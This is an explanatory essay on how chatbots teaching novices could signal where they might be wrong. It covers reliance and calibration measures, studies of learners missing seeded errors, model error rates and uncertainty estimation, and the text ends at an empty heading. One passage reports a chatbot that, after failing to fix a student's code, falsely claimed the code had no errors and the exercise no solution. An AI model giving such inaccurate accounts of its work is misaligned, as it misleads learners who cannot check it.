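# How an AI explaining unfamiliar subjects to novices should signal where it might be wrong

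## What reliance, calibration and learning mean when the user is a beginner

An AI chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Many people use chatbots to learn about new subjects, such as statistics, tax law or the immune system. The explanations are fluent and mostly right, but some statements in them are wrong. Signals of doubt are marks in or around an explanation that show where it might be wrong. They include hedges (such as "I think" or "I'm not sure, but"), numeric confidence ("70% confident"), disclaimers, highlighted passages and links to sources.

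People who know a subject can often do without signals of where an AI might be wrong. An accountant, for example, can compare an AI's summary of a tax rule with the rule itself. A novice, meaning a learner who knows too little of a subject to judge an explanation by its content, has only the wording, the sources and the general manner of the text to go on, and a language model can word a false statement as confidently as a true one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that people can check an AI's recommendation only if they know enough about the task to recognise a good solution. It gives a maze as an easy case, because anyone can trace a path drawn through it and confirm that the path reaches the exit. Explanations of unfamiliar subjects seldom allow that kind of check.

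### An example: confidence intervals

Suppose a beginner asks an AI what a confidence interval is and receives these five sentences.

1. A confidence interval is a range of values, worked out from a sample, that serves as an estimate of an unknown figure for a whole population.
2. If you measure 100 adults from a town, you might get a 95% confidence interval of 168 cm to 172 cm for the town's mean height.
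3. This means there is a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 168 cm and 172 cm.
4. A larger sample usually gives a narrower interval.
5. A 99% interval from the same sample would be wider than the 95% one.

Sentence 3 is wrong. The town's true mean height is a fixed number, even though nobody knows it. The sample is what varies, and another 100 adults would give another interval. The 95% is a property of the method: if a researcher drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true mean. Write $\mu$ for the true mean, and $L$ and $U$ for the two ends of the interval before anyone has drawn the sample. Then

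$$P(L \le \mu \le U) = 0.95.$$

Once the sample is collected, $L$ and $U$ become 168 and 172, and $\mu$ either lies between them or does not. To give a probability for that particular interval, a statistician has to start with a probability distribution for the mean itself. This is the Bayesian method, and it produces a credible interval rather than a confidence interval.

The distinction matters because the two interpretations sometimes give plainly different answers. Suppose an instrument gives readings spread evenly within half a unit on either side of the true value, and we use the range between two readings as the interval. It contains the true value when the readings fall on opposite sides of it, which happens half the time, so it is a 50% confidence interval. But if the readings are 0.8 apart, they must be on opposite sides, so the interval certainly contains the true value. Intervals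 from readings 0.01 apart, which are also 50% confidence intervals, contain it only about 1% of the time.

A statistician would question sentence 3, but to a beginner it sounds like the sentences around it and fits what "95% confidence" seems to mean. Learners rarely notice errors of this sort, including those that experimenters have planted.

### Reliance as two rates

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is something a person observably does. The two can diverge, since a student may tell a questionnaire that chatbots are untrustworthy and copy the answer anyway. Over-reliance is accepting an AI statement that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring one that is right. Each is a rate with its own denominator:

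$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong statements accepted}}{\text{all wrong statements}}\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{right statements rejected}}{\text{all right statements}}$$

Appropriate reliance means accepting right statements and rejecting or checking wrong ones, which keeps both rates low.

A reader who accepts all five sentences about confidence intervals has an over-reliance rate of 100%, having accepted the only false one, and an under-reliance rate of 0%. A reader who distrusts chatbots and rejects all five has the reverse. This reader avoids one misconception but does not learn what a confidence interval is. A fall in over-reliance therefore cannot be judged a success without also checking under-reliance.

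*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports a case where less over-reliance on AI advice came with more under-reliance. In the study, 400 people answered questions alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. One task was to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Some participants received advice that showed the calculation but not the final number. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, over-reliance was 57% in this group, against 85% among people who received ordinary advice, and under-reliance was 33%, against 9%. The researchers also divided the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, so a value of 1 means people follow both equally often. This ratio was 1.18 without the final number and 1.07 with ordinary advice, a difference that chance could easily produce.

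A single combined figure can mislead in the opposite direction. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet when the advice was wrong, people overrode it less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The gain came from cases where the advice was right, so it doesn't help a beginner looking at sentence 3.

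Researchers disagree about which acceptances should count as over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person first decided correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong advice. This is meant to isolate the AI's influence, since someone who was wrong both before and after may not have been misled by it. Raees and Papangelis found measures of this kind in 10 of their 22 studies and the plain rates in another 10. The stricter measure suits a doctor who already has a provisional diagnosis, but the plain rates are better for beginners. A person who has never heard of confidence intervals has no correct view to abandon, so the stricter measure would not count their acceptance of sentence 3 as over-reliance.

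Fok and Weld raise another objection to the plain rates, which is that they grade people by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would instead judge the person's strategy, and call reliance appropriate when people follow their own judgment or the AI's, whichever they can expect to be better. This seems a fair way to judge the reader, since a novice who accepts sentence 3 from a usually accurate AI that gave no warning has done nothing foolish. But the novice still comes away with a false belief, and anyone designing the explanation needs to count such beliefs.

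The amount of doubt is also separate from its placement. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a reliance level

$$\gamma=\Pr[a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}],$$

the probability that a person's final choice $a$ is the AI's recommendation $y^{AI}$ when it differs from the person's own, $y^{H}$. They compare it with the level of an ideally rational person who has the same information. Someone can match the ideal level and still lose by following the AI on the wrong occasions, a cost they call discrimination loss. A reader who rejects exactly one of the five sentences has the right amount of doubt. If the rejected sentence is number 4, the doubt has done only harm. A blanket disclaimer, meaning a fixed warning that the AI can make mistakes, may prompt some people to look harder, but it carries no information about where to look. A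 targeted signal, a mark of doubt attached to a particular statement, can carry that information.

### Calibration, discrimination and the scores for them

A targeted signal depends on some estimate of how likely each statement is to be right. One thing to ask of such estimates is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of such statements that are true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, put the standard as follows: among the predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. With $y=1$ for a right statement, $y=0$ for a wrong one and $\hat p$ for the confidence,

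$$P(y=1\mid \hat p=p)=p.$$

Of all the statements that carry the label "70% confident", 70% should be true.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right statements from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong statement at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half:

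$$\text{AUROC}=P(\hat p_{\text{right}}>\hat p_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12 P(\hat p_{\text{right}}=\hat p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that confidence perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so raising every score by ten points changes calibration but not AUROC.

The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome over $N$ statements:

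$$BS=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A confidence of 90% costs 0.01 on a true statement and 0.81 on a false one. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Sort the statements into groups that share the same confidence $\hat p_k$. Let $w_k$ be the share of all statements in group $k$, $\bar y_k$ the share of that group that is right, and $\bar y$ the share of all statements that is right. Then

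$$BS=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\hat p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability, despite its name, is the calibration error, so a low value is good. Resolution measures discrimination and is large when some groups are much more accurate than others. Uncertainty depends only on how often the AI is right.

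Calibration is much easier to achieve than discrimination. An AI that is right 90% of the time can attach "90%" to every statement and be perfectly calibrated, but the reader still can't tell which statements are more likely to be wrong. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) add in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that miscalibration is also easier to repair. A developer can rescale the numbers afterwards, but rescaling that keeps the statements in the same order cannot improve discrimination.

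In practice, some models' stated confidence varies little, much like the constant "90%". Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared ways of measuring confidence in small language models on 842 questions. Confidence that the models put into words had a smaller calibration error than agreement among repeated answers to the same question (0.002 against 0.008), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064), because its values clustered near the average accuracy. Someone choosing between the two measures by calibration alone would therefore have picked the less informative one.

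### What a flag is worth

Suppose an AI makes 100 statements to a beginner, 10 of them wrong, and a signal flags 80% of the wrong statements and 10% of the right ones. It flags 8 wrong statements and 9 right ones, so 47% of the 17 flagged statements are wrong. Of the 83 unflagged statements, 2 are wrong, or about 2%.

Now suppose the AI improves until only 1 statement in 100 is wrong, and the signal stays the same. Out of 1,000 statements it flags 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 right ones. Only about 7% of the flags now point at an error. In general, if $b$ is the share of statements that are wrong (the base rate), $s$ the share of wrong statements that the signal flags and $f$ the share of right statements that it flags,

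$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+f\,(1-b)}.$$

The signal's AUROC is 0.85 in both cases because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. But the two signals would feel very different to a learner, because about thirteen in fourteen of the more accurate AI's flags are false alarms. Bringing the share of correct flags back to 47% would mean cutting false flags from 10% of right statements to about 0.9%. A more accurate AI therefore needs a more precise signal for its flags to be worth a beginner's attention.

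A flagged statement with a 47% chance of being wrong is still slightly more likely to be right. A reader who accepts all 100 statements judges 90 of them correctly. One who rejects every flagged statement judges 89 correctly, which is slightly worse unless believing a falsehood does more harm than missing a truth. A reader who looks up the 17 flagged statements in a dependable source and accepts the rest gets 98 right. Most of the flag's value comes from showing readers which statements are worth checking, and readers lose that value if they assume every flagged statement is false.

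The same 100 statements show what happens when an AI never hedges or always does.

| Confidence attached to the statements | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every statement (never hedges) | 0.010 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| 50% on every statement (always hedges) | 0.160 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 90% on every statement | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
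| 53% on flagged statements, 98% on the rest | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.85 |

Never hedging scores better than always attaching 50%, because the AI is right most of the time. Both have zero resolution, so neither helps the reader find an error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count a model that hedges on every response as a calibration failure, along with one that is confidently wrong. Putting "I think" before all five sentences about confidence intervals makes the error in sentence 3 no easier to find, and it makes the four correct sentences look weaker than they should.

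### A right answer now and knowledge later

All of these measures describe how a learner does while the explanation is on screen. But a student may also have to sit an exam next month, or make sense of a medical study next year, with no AI available. Only an unaided test, which the learner takes without the AI, measures whether they can do that.

The two aims often agree. A student who accepts sentence 3 will probably get the homework wrong tonight and the exam question wrong later. But the aims can also conflict. If the AI flags sentence 3 and prints the correct reading beside it, the student can copy the correction without thinking about why the original is wrong. If the AI instead flags the sentence and asks the student to work out what would happen over 100 repeated samples, some students will get that wrong tonight, but those who get it right may remember it for longer. Reliance rates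 on the homework would favour the printed correction, regardless of which method taught students more.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports that novices did not learn best from the display that described the AI most accurately. The researchers asked 300 novices to judge the probability that a pictured white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be evidence of cancer. Participants first practised with the correct answers, then with predictions from an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, and finally judged new cells with no help. In the second stage, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the labels.

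Only the group that had seen the overcautious probabilities was better calibrated on the unaided test than at the start. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. This is probably because the novices began far too confident, and a display with justifiably high confidence in its answers did not show them the lower confidence that suited their own ability. The group became more cautious in general but did not learn which cells were hard, and its discrimination improved no more than that of the other groups. The paper also cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI's help when its displayed confidence was more extreme, so a display that improves immediate decisions could be a poor one to learn from.

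Judging pictures of cells is very different from reading an explanation of statistics. The unaided test also came in the same session, so the experiment provides no evidence about what people retain. The researchers argue that the AI's calibrated probability should stay available, and that anyone who adjusts the display for teaching should do so openly. They do not recommend misreporting confidence to learners.

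## What a chatbot's errors do to beginners

The classifier in the white-blood-cell experiment gave only labels and probabilities. A chatbot gives explanations, and a beginner has to learn from them even though some are wrong. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this with people learning introductory statistics. Most participants struggled to detect the chatbot's mistakes, and the mistakes they missed harmed their learning.

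### Seeded errors in a statistics course

The researchers built a chatbot and placed it in an online learning environment similar to Coursera's. They programmed it to make a specific, deliberate factual error, called a seeded error, about the topic each learner was studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot as much or as little as they liked.

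Participants could check the chatbot's answers against an online textbook and search engines throughout, and they could earn a small bonus by reporting problems with a button on every response. Yet they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), published by the university where lead researcher Tiffany Li works. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

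The 15% could be an underestimate, because some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it. It is probably not far off, since a learner who spotted the error and found the right answer should have scored about as well as the error-free group. The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning it lacked full random assignment, and the researchers used statistical methods to estimate cause and effect. Differences between the groups probably can't explain a gap of about 35 percentage points. But participants could use the chatbot while solving these problems, so their scores are weak evidence of how long any false beliefs lasted. Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief in their own ability to succeed (self-efficacy).

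People with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report the chatbot's errors, but practice scores dropped most among women and people who knew less statistics beforehand. Whether learners report an error is therefore only partly related to whether it misleads them. A learner who already knows some statistics may leave an error unreported and still solve the problem from memory. It is unclear why women's scores dropped more than men's.

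According to Stevens News, Li advises instructors that students perhaps shouldn't use such a chatbot when they first meet a concept. They could use it later, once they know the basics and are preparing for a test. This would probably reduce the harm, but it would also withhold explanations from the people who most want them, and it wouldn't help someone learning without an instructor.

### A trial in which wrong feedback still helped

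In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, presented at the same 2025 conference, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback written by a language model, with errors in none of the cases for one group, half for another and all for the third. The fourth group received no feedback. Each lesson began and ended with the same two questions, and the learning gain was the change in average score from the first set to the second.

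The group whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly, as did the group whose feedback was always right, and both gained significantly more than the group with no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong also spent more time on the task and reported more confusion than those without feedback. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and may have thought harder about the mathematics as a result.

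Learners rated the feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong, which supports the first part of this explanation. Those who knew more mathematics beforehand were better at recognising wrong feedback. The evidence that harder thinking caused the gain is weaker, since extra time and confusion could accompany the gain without causing it.

The questions were also repeated, so the result doesn't show whether learners understood the topic or only got better at those particular questions. Having seen the questions before cannot alone explain why learners who received feedback gained more, because the group without feedback had the same advantage. Wrong feedback may also have been partly useful. A worked solution with one arithmetic slip counts as erroneous, but a learner can still pick up the method from it.

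The published abstract contradicts itself on whether learners found the wrong feedback useful. According to one sentence, the 100% group rated its feedback as more useful than the 0% and 50% groups rated theirs, but according to a later sentence, perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. The usefulness ratings are therefore best left out of the argument.

The group whose feedback was wrong half the time is the most relevant to real chatbot tutors. The abstract lists significant gains only for the 0% and 100% groups, and only these two did significantly better than the group with no feedback. This doesn't show that half-wrong feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong, because the difference between a significant and a non-significant result can itself be due to chance. But there is good reason to expect mixed feedback to be harder to handle. A learner who catches two or three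 mistakes can stop believing feedback that is always wrong, but has to judge each message separately when half of them are right. Real chatbot tutors are wrong much less than half the time, so their users get even less warning.

The two experiments also made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that made none, while the surprising result from Steinbach and colleagues comes from comparing wrong feedback with no feedback. A faulty chatbot could be much worse than an accurate one and still be better than no chatbot.

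### Why beginners miss errors

Many of Li's participants checked an answer only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. This works well for people who know the subject, but novices often have no beliefs that a wrong answer would contradict, so they don't check it.

Checking only what conflicts with prior belief works even less well for a learner who starts with a misconception. Someone who already thinks that "95% confidence" means a 95% probability will find that sentence 3 in the confidence-interval example matches their belief, and may accept it without checking. If the chatbot instead gives the correct interpretation, it will seem suspicious to them.

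Other participants skipped checking because they assumed the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often, although deferring to an apparent expert is often sensible and a beginner has to defer to somebody. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, name excessive trust, cognitive overload and the pursuit of short-term gains as causes.

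But lower trust might not change what students do. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but were reluctant to ask them for help, partly from fear of looking incompetent. They relied heavily on AI because it was always available and nobody would judge their questions. One called it "terrible at math" and still used it when stuck at two in the morning. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that a student may know chatbots make mistakes and have nobody else to ask.

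Fluency makes this worse, because writing quality is one of the few things a novice can judge. In a study of automated feedback on physics problems, *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), 27 students who received correct feedback rated its correctness 4.3 out of 5 on average, and nine who received incorrect feedback rated it 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine students in one group, the study could easily have missed a real one. Only two students mentioned errors in their written comments.

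A fluent explanation can also help people find an error, if they can follow the reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and a model that was right 60% of the time. When people saw only the model's answer, they recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time. When they also saw an explanation written by a language model, they recovered 47.5% of the time, and they agreed with right answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%). LSAT questions contain most of what a reader needs to judge an argument, so the reader can find a weak step in the explanation. But an explanation of confidence intervals depends on facts about sampling that a beginner doesn't yet know. Even on the LSAT questions, people with explanations failed to recover from more than half of the model's mistakes.

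### How students say they notice errors

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations, which are false or invented content in a model's output. Slightly more than half of the usable comments described judging the answer directly. The most common sign was that an answer seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Some students were suspicious of answers that were too long, too general or without sources.

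The remaining 46% of comments described checking the model's answer. In about 70% of these, students compared the answer with something outside the model, such as lecture slides or a book, or ran the code it had written. In the other 30%, they used the same model to check, for example by repeating the question to see whether the answer changed.

These students had several years of training in the subjects they mostly asked about, and they could describe only the errors they had noticed. A first-time learner of statistics has less sense of what a logical or expected answer looks like. Checking answers against slides and books is more promising, but Li's participants had a textbook and a search engine and still missed most errors. Beginners need a reason to check a particular sentence against the textbook, and a targeted signal could provide one.

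People who have studied a subject can spot a chatbot's errors much better than beginners can. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed four physics solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two of them wrong, to 38 engineering students who had taken or were taking a relevant course. The students accepted wrong solutions 7.9% of the time and rejected right ones 21.1% of the time, so trusting the model too little was the larger problem. The paper concludes that engineering students do not reliably detect hallucinations, which is a harsh reading of these figures.

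Knowledge of physics probably explains much of the contrast with Li's participants, but the difference in tasks may also have contributed. Deutsch and Oca asked students to judge whether each solution was correct, which put them on the lookout for mistakes. Li's participants were busy learning and had to decide for themselves when to be suspicious.

The two studies also differ on how experience with AI relates to catching its errors. Li's participants who had used chatbots less reported fewer errors, whereas the engineering students who used AI more often were worse at judging its solutions. Both findings are correlations, and the second comes from four questions and 38 people. It would be premature to tell beginners that more practice with chatbots will make them better at catching errors.

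### Slips and plausible misconceptions

Whether learners notice an error depends partly on what kind of error it is. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote for 70 students after a mock statistics exam in Munich in January 2024. The 7% error rate describes an old model, but the errors are still useful examples. GPT-4 made them even though it had the correct answers and the scoring guidelines, and the researchers counted as an error anything that might mislead a first-semester student.

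Students could recognise some of the errors because they conflicted with something in front of them. In one question, students had to interpret a regression coefficient of 0.3021 in a model relating household income to holiday spending. Ten correctly answered that each additional euro of income went with about 0.30 euros more spending. The feedback marked them wrong and gave 30 cents as the correct answer. In another case, the feedback on a table about cats and dogs referred to birds and fishes. Such mistakes still waste time and cause frustration, and they may mislead an unsure student.

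Other errors were plausible explanations of the wrong idea. One exam question used a variable that recorded whether a household had any children, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In 30 cases the feedback treated it as the number of children. Suppose the variable's coefficient for holiday spending were 200 euros. Correctly read, this means that households with children spend 200 euros more on average than those without, other things being equal. On the mistaken reading, each additional child adds 200 euros, so a family with three children would spend 600 euros more. The mistaken reading is easy to understand and sounds reasonable, and a student who accepts it will misread other regressions in the same way.

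The errors were also more common where students were least able to catch them. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right answers. A student who got a problem wrong expects a correction and has little basis for rejecting a bad one, while a student who solved it correctly has a reason to question feedback that says otherwise.

Faulty code often fails when someone runs it. This gives beginners in programming a check that most explanations lack, but they can't always use it. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose chatbot failed several times to fix faulty code. Its final answer was that the code had no errors and the exercise had no solution. Another student had an error message they couldn't understand and a chatbot reply that the error was gone. Both students had evidence that something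 was wrong, but it didn't show them what was wrong or whether the fault lay with the chatbot, the exercise or themselves.

The difference between slips and plausible misconceptions may partly explain why wrong feedback helped in one 2025 experiment and wrong explanations did so much harm in the other. Herklotz and colleagues suggest that students who confidently notice an error could learn from the extra time they spend on it, much as Steinbach's team proposed. Students don't get this benefit from a misconception they fail to notice. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same novices both kinds of error in the same lesson.

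### How often current models are wrong

Error rates from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. The Hechinger Report described a study from that year in which ChatGPT's error rate was 25% on basic high-school algebra, 47% on intermediate algebra and 27% on college algebra. When the researchers had ChatGPT solve each problem ten times and took the most common answer, the rates fell to zero, 2% and 2%. This method works when a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

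A chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 two standard tests of physics concepts, repeating every question 100 times. It chose the right answer 76% of the time on 20 mechanics questions and 57% of the time on 26 questions about electricity and magnetism. It never answered three of the mechanics questions correctly, and on two of those it gave the same wrong answer all 100 times. A student who checked either answer by asking again would have been falsely reassured.

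OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with stronger models. The tests also used screenshots, so some of the errors may come from misreading diagrams, and they allowed the model to answer only with a letter. For these reasons, the figures probably overstate how often a current model makes mistakes when it explains basic physics in words.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 newer models from several companies on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and measured how consistently each model was right across variants and repeated tries. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to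 92.4%.

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this gap. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, because

$$0.97^4\approx 0.89.$$

Even if each statement in a lesson is 99% likely to be right, a lesson of 30 statements has about a 26% chance of containing at least one error. A chatbot's single-try score is therefore a poor guide to whether a beginner will encounter a false statement during a lesson.

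In the same results, the five best models got at least one answer right in every family, so asking again in slightly different words might expose many of their errors. A beginner would still have to work out which of the conflicting answers was correct. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, which suggests that written explanations without pictures are more dependable than the overall scores imply. But the researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising and did not sample the explanations that beginners ask for, so the scores can't be converted into an error rate for lessons in statistics or tax law.

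Errors can be much rarer when a tutor has a narrow job and good materials. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi ran in five UK secondary schools in mid-2025. Their model drafted 3,617 messages to students aged 13 to 15, and human tutors approved or changed each one before sending it. The tutors later found five factual errors, about one in every 720 messages.

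The conditions were unusually favourable. The model received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, and was instructed to guide students mainly by asking questions, which leaves less room for false statements. The tutors also looked for errors only in messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count omits any error they approved the first time. A chatbot explaining an unfamiliar subject from scratch has none of this support. But if open-ended explanations ever become this accurate, false alarms will be an even bigger problem for signals of doubt, and beginners will have even less reason to expect the occasional error.

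## How well a model can tell which of its statements are wrong

The rates in the earlier example of 100 statements, where the flags caught 80% of the wrong ones and marked 10% of the right ones, were hypothetical. A real signal can be no more accurate than the estimate of error behind it. If a model's errors can't be distinguished from its correct statements, no wording or colour will help a beginner find the errors. Developers mostly estimate the chance of an error from the probabilities of the model's words, the agreement among repeated answers, the confidence the model states on request, or activity inside the network.

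### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are the input to the simplest estimate. As *Semantic Energy* (2025) sets out, the probability of a whole answer $x$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$ is the product

$$p(x\mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t},q),$$

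where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The output is a single number, and a low one counts as a sign of doubt.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer scores 36% and a 40-token answer 13%, although the model is equally sure of each token. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes most of this effect, but the score still depends on phrasing. "A bigger sample narrows the interval" and "the interval gets narrower as the sample grows" mean the same thing, and the model divides its probability between them, so each sentence has a lower probability than the meaning they share. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as mixing uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing.

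The estimate works better when the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, but explanations for beginners have no option letters. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that the probabilities of these letters separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 in four models that answered without reasoning. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and this working usually settles the answer in advance. The final token then has a probability near 100%, which reveals little about any doubt along the way. Many providers also hide token probabilities.

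### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach needs only the model's text. It compares several answers to the same question, which can differ because chatbots usually pick each token partly at random. If the answers agree, they are probably right, and if they conflict, at least one must be wrong. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

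Take the claim that halving the width of a confidence interval requires a sample four times as large. This is correct, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To score the claim, a developer asks the model the underlying question ten times. Suppose six answers amount to "four times as large", though one puts it as "quadruple it" and another as "400 people instead of 100". Three answers are "twice as large" and one is "eight times as large". A second program compares the answers and groups any two that imply each other, which gives three groups. *HalluScan* (2026) defines the share of each group as its number of answers divided by the number of samples, and the semantic entropy as

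$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\ln p_k .$$

With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1,

$$H=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90.$$

The score ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to $\ln 10\approx 2.30$, when all ten differ in meaning. The claim's score is therefore moderate, and a developer might attach a mild warning to it.

The entropy is calculated from all ten samples, so it would also be 0.90 if the chatbot had shown the learner the wrong answer, "twice as large". To tell the two answers apart, a developer can use the share of samples that agree with the displayed answer, which is 60% for the right answer and 30% for the wrong one. Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one answer.

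Now suppose the developer asks what a 95% confidence interval of 168 cm to 172 cm means, and all ten answers repeat the mistake in sentence 3, that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying in that range. There is one group with a share of 1, so $H=-1\ln 1=0$, the same score that ten correct answers would get. The method detects variation between answers, so it misses a misconception that appears in all of them. It is especially likely to miss common misconceptions, because the text that models learn from probably repeats them many times. The physics questions on which GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer 100 times out of 100 would also have scored zero.

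### Stated confidence

A developer can also give the model a question and its answer and ask it to rate its confidence, for example from 0 to 100. This method works with any chatbot. The model generates the rating in the same way as any other text, so there is no separate calculation to inspect. In a variant called P(True), the developer asks the model whether the answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score.

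One weakness is that the ratings often bunch together. In one of Kumaran's tests, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time, which makes it almost impossible to rank its answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 91.4% of the ratings from models without reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models. In the same study, reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with their actual chance of being right, against 0.48 for the other models. But overconfidence grew as questions became harder.

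The format in which a model is asked to answer also affects how well it expresses doubt. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B puzzles whose evidence left the answer open, such as one where a pencil could be in either of two boxes. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5. Amplifying 20 internal features that drove expressions of doubt corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers in words, but only 1 of 241 overconfident scores. These rates come from one small model with reasoning turned off, but they show that a numerical score can carry less information about a model's doubt than a word such as "might".

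### Readings of internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for answers already marked right or wrong and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe then uses the activations for a new answer to estimate the probability that it is right. This method requires marked answers and access to the model's activations, and a probe trained on one kind of question may do worse on another.

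Probes can't recover information that the activations lack. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran's probe for correctness reached an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly the same as token probabilities and stated ratings combined. *Semantic Entropy Probes* instead trains probes to estimate semantic entropy from the activations, which avoids repeated sampling. These probes would probably miss misconceptions that the model repeats across samples, because they are trained to predict semantic entropy, which misses them too.

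### Errors that repeat every time

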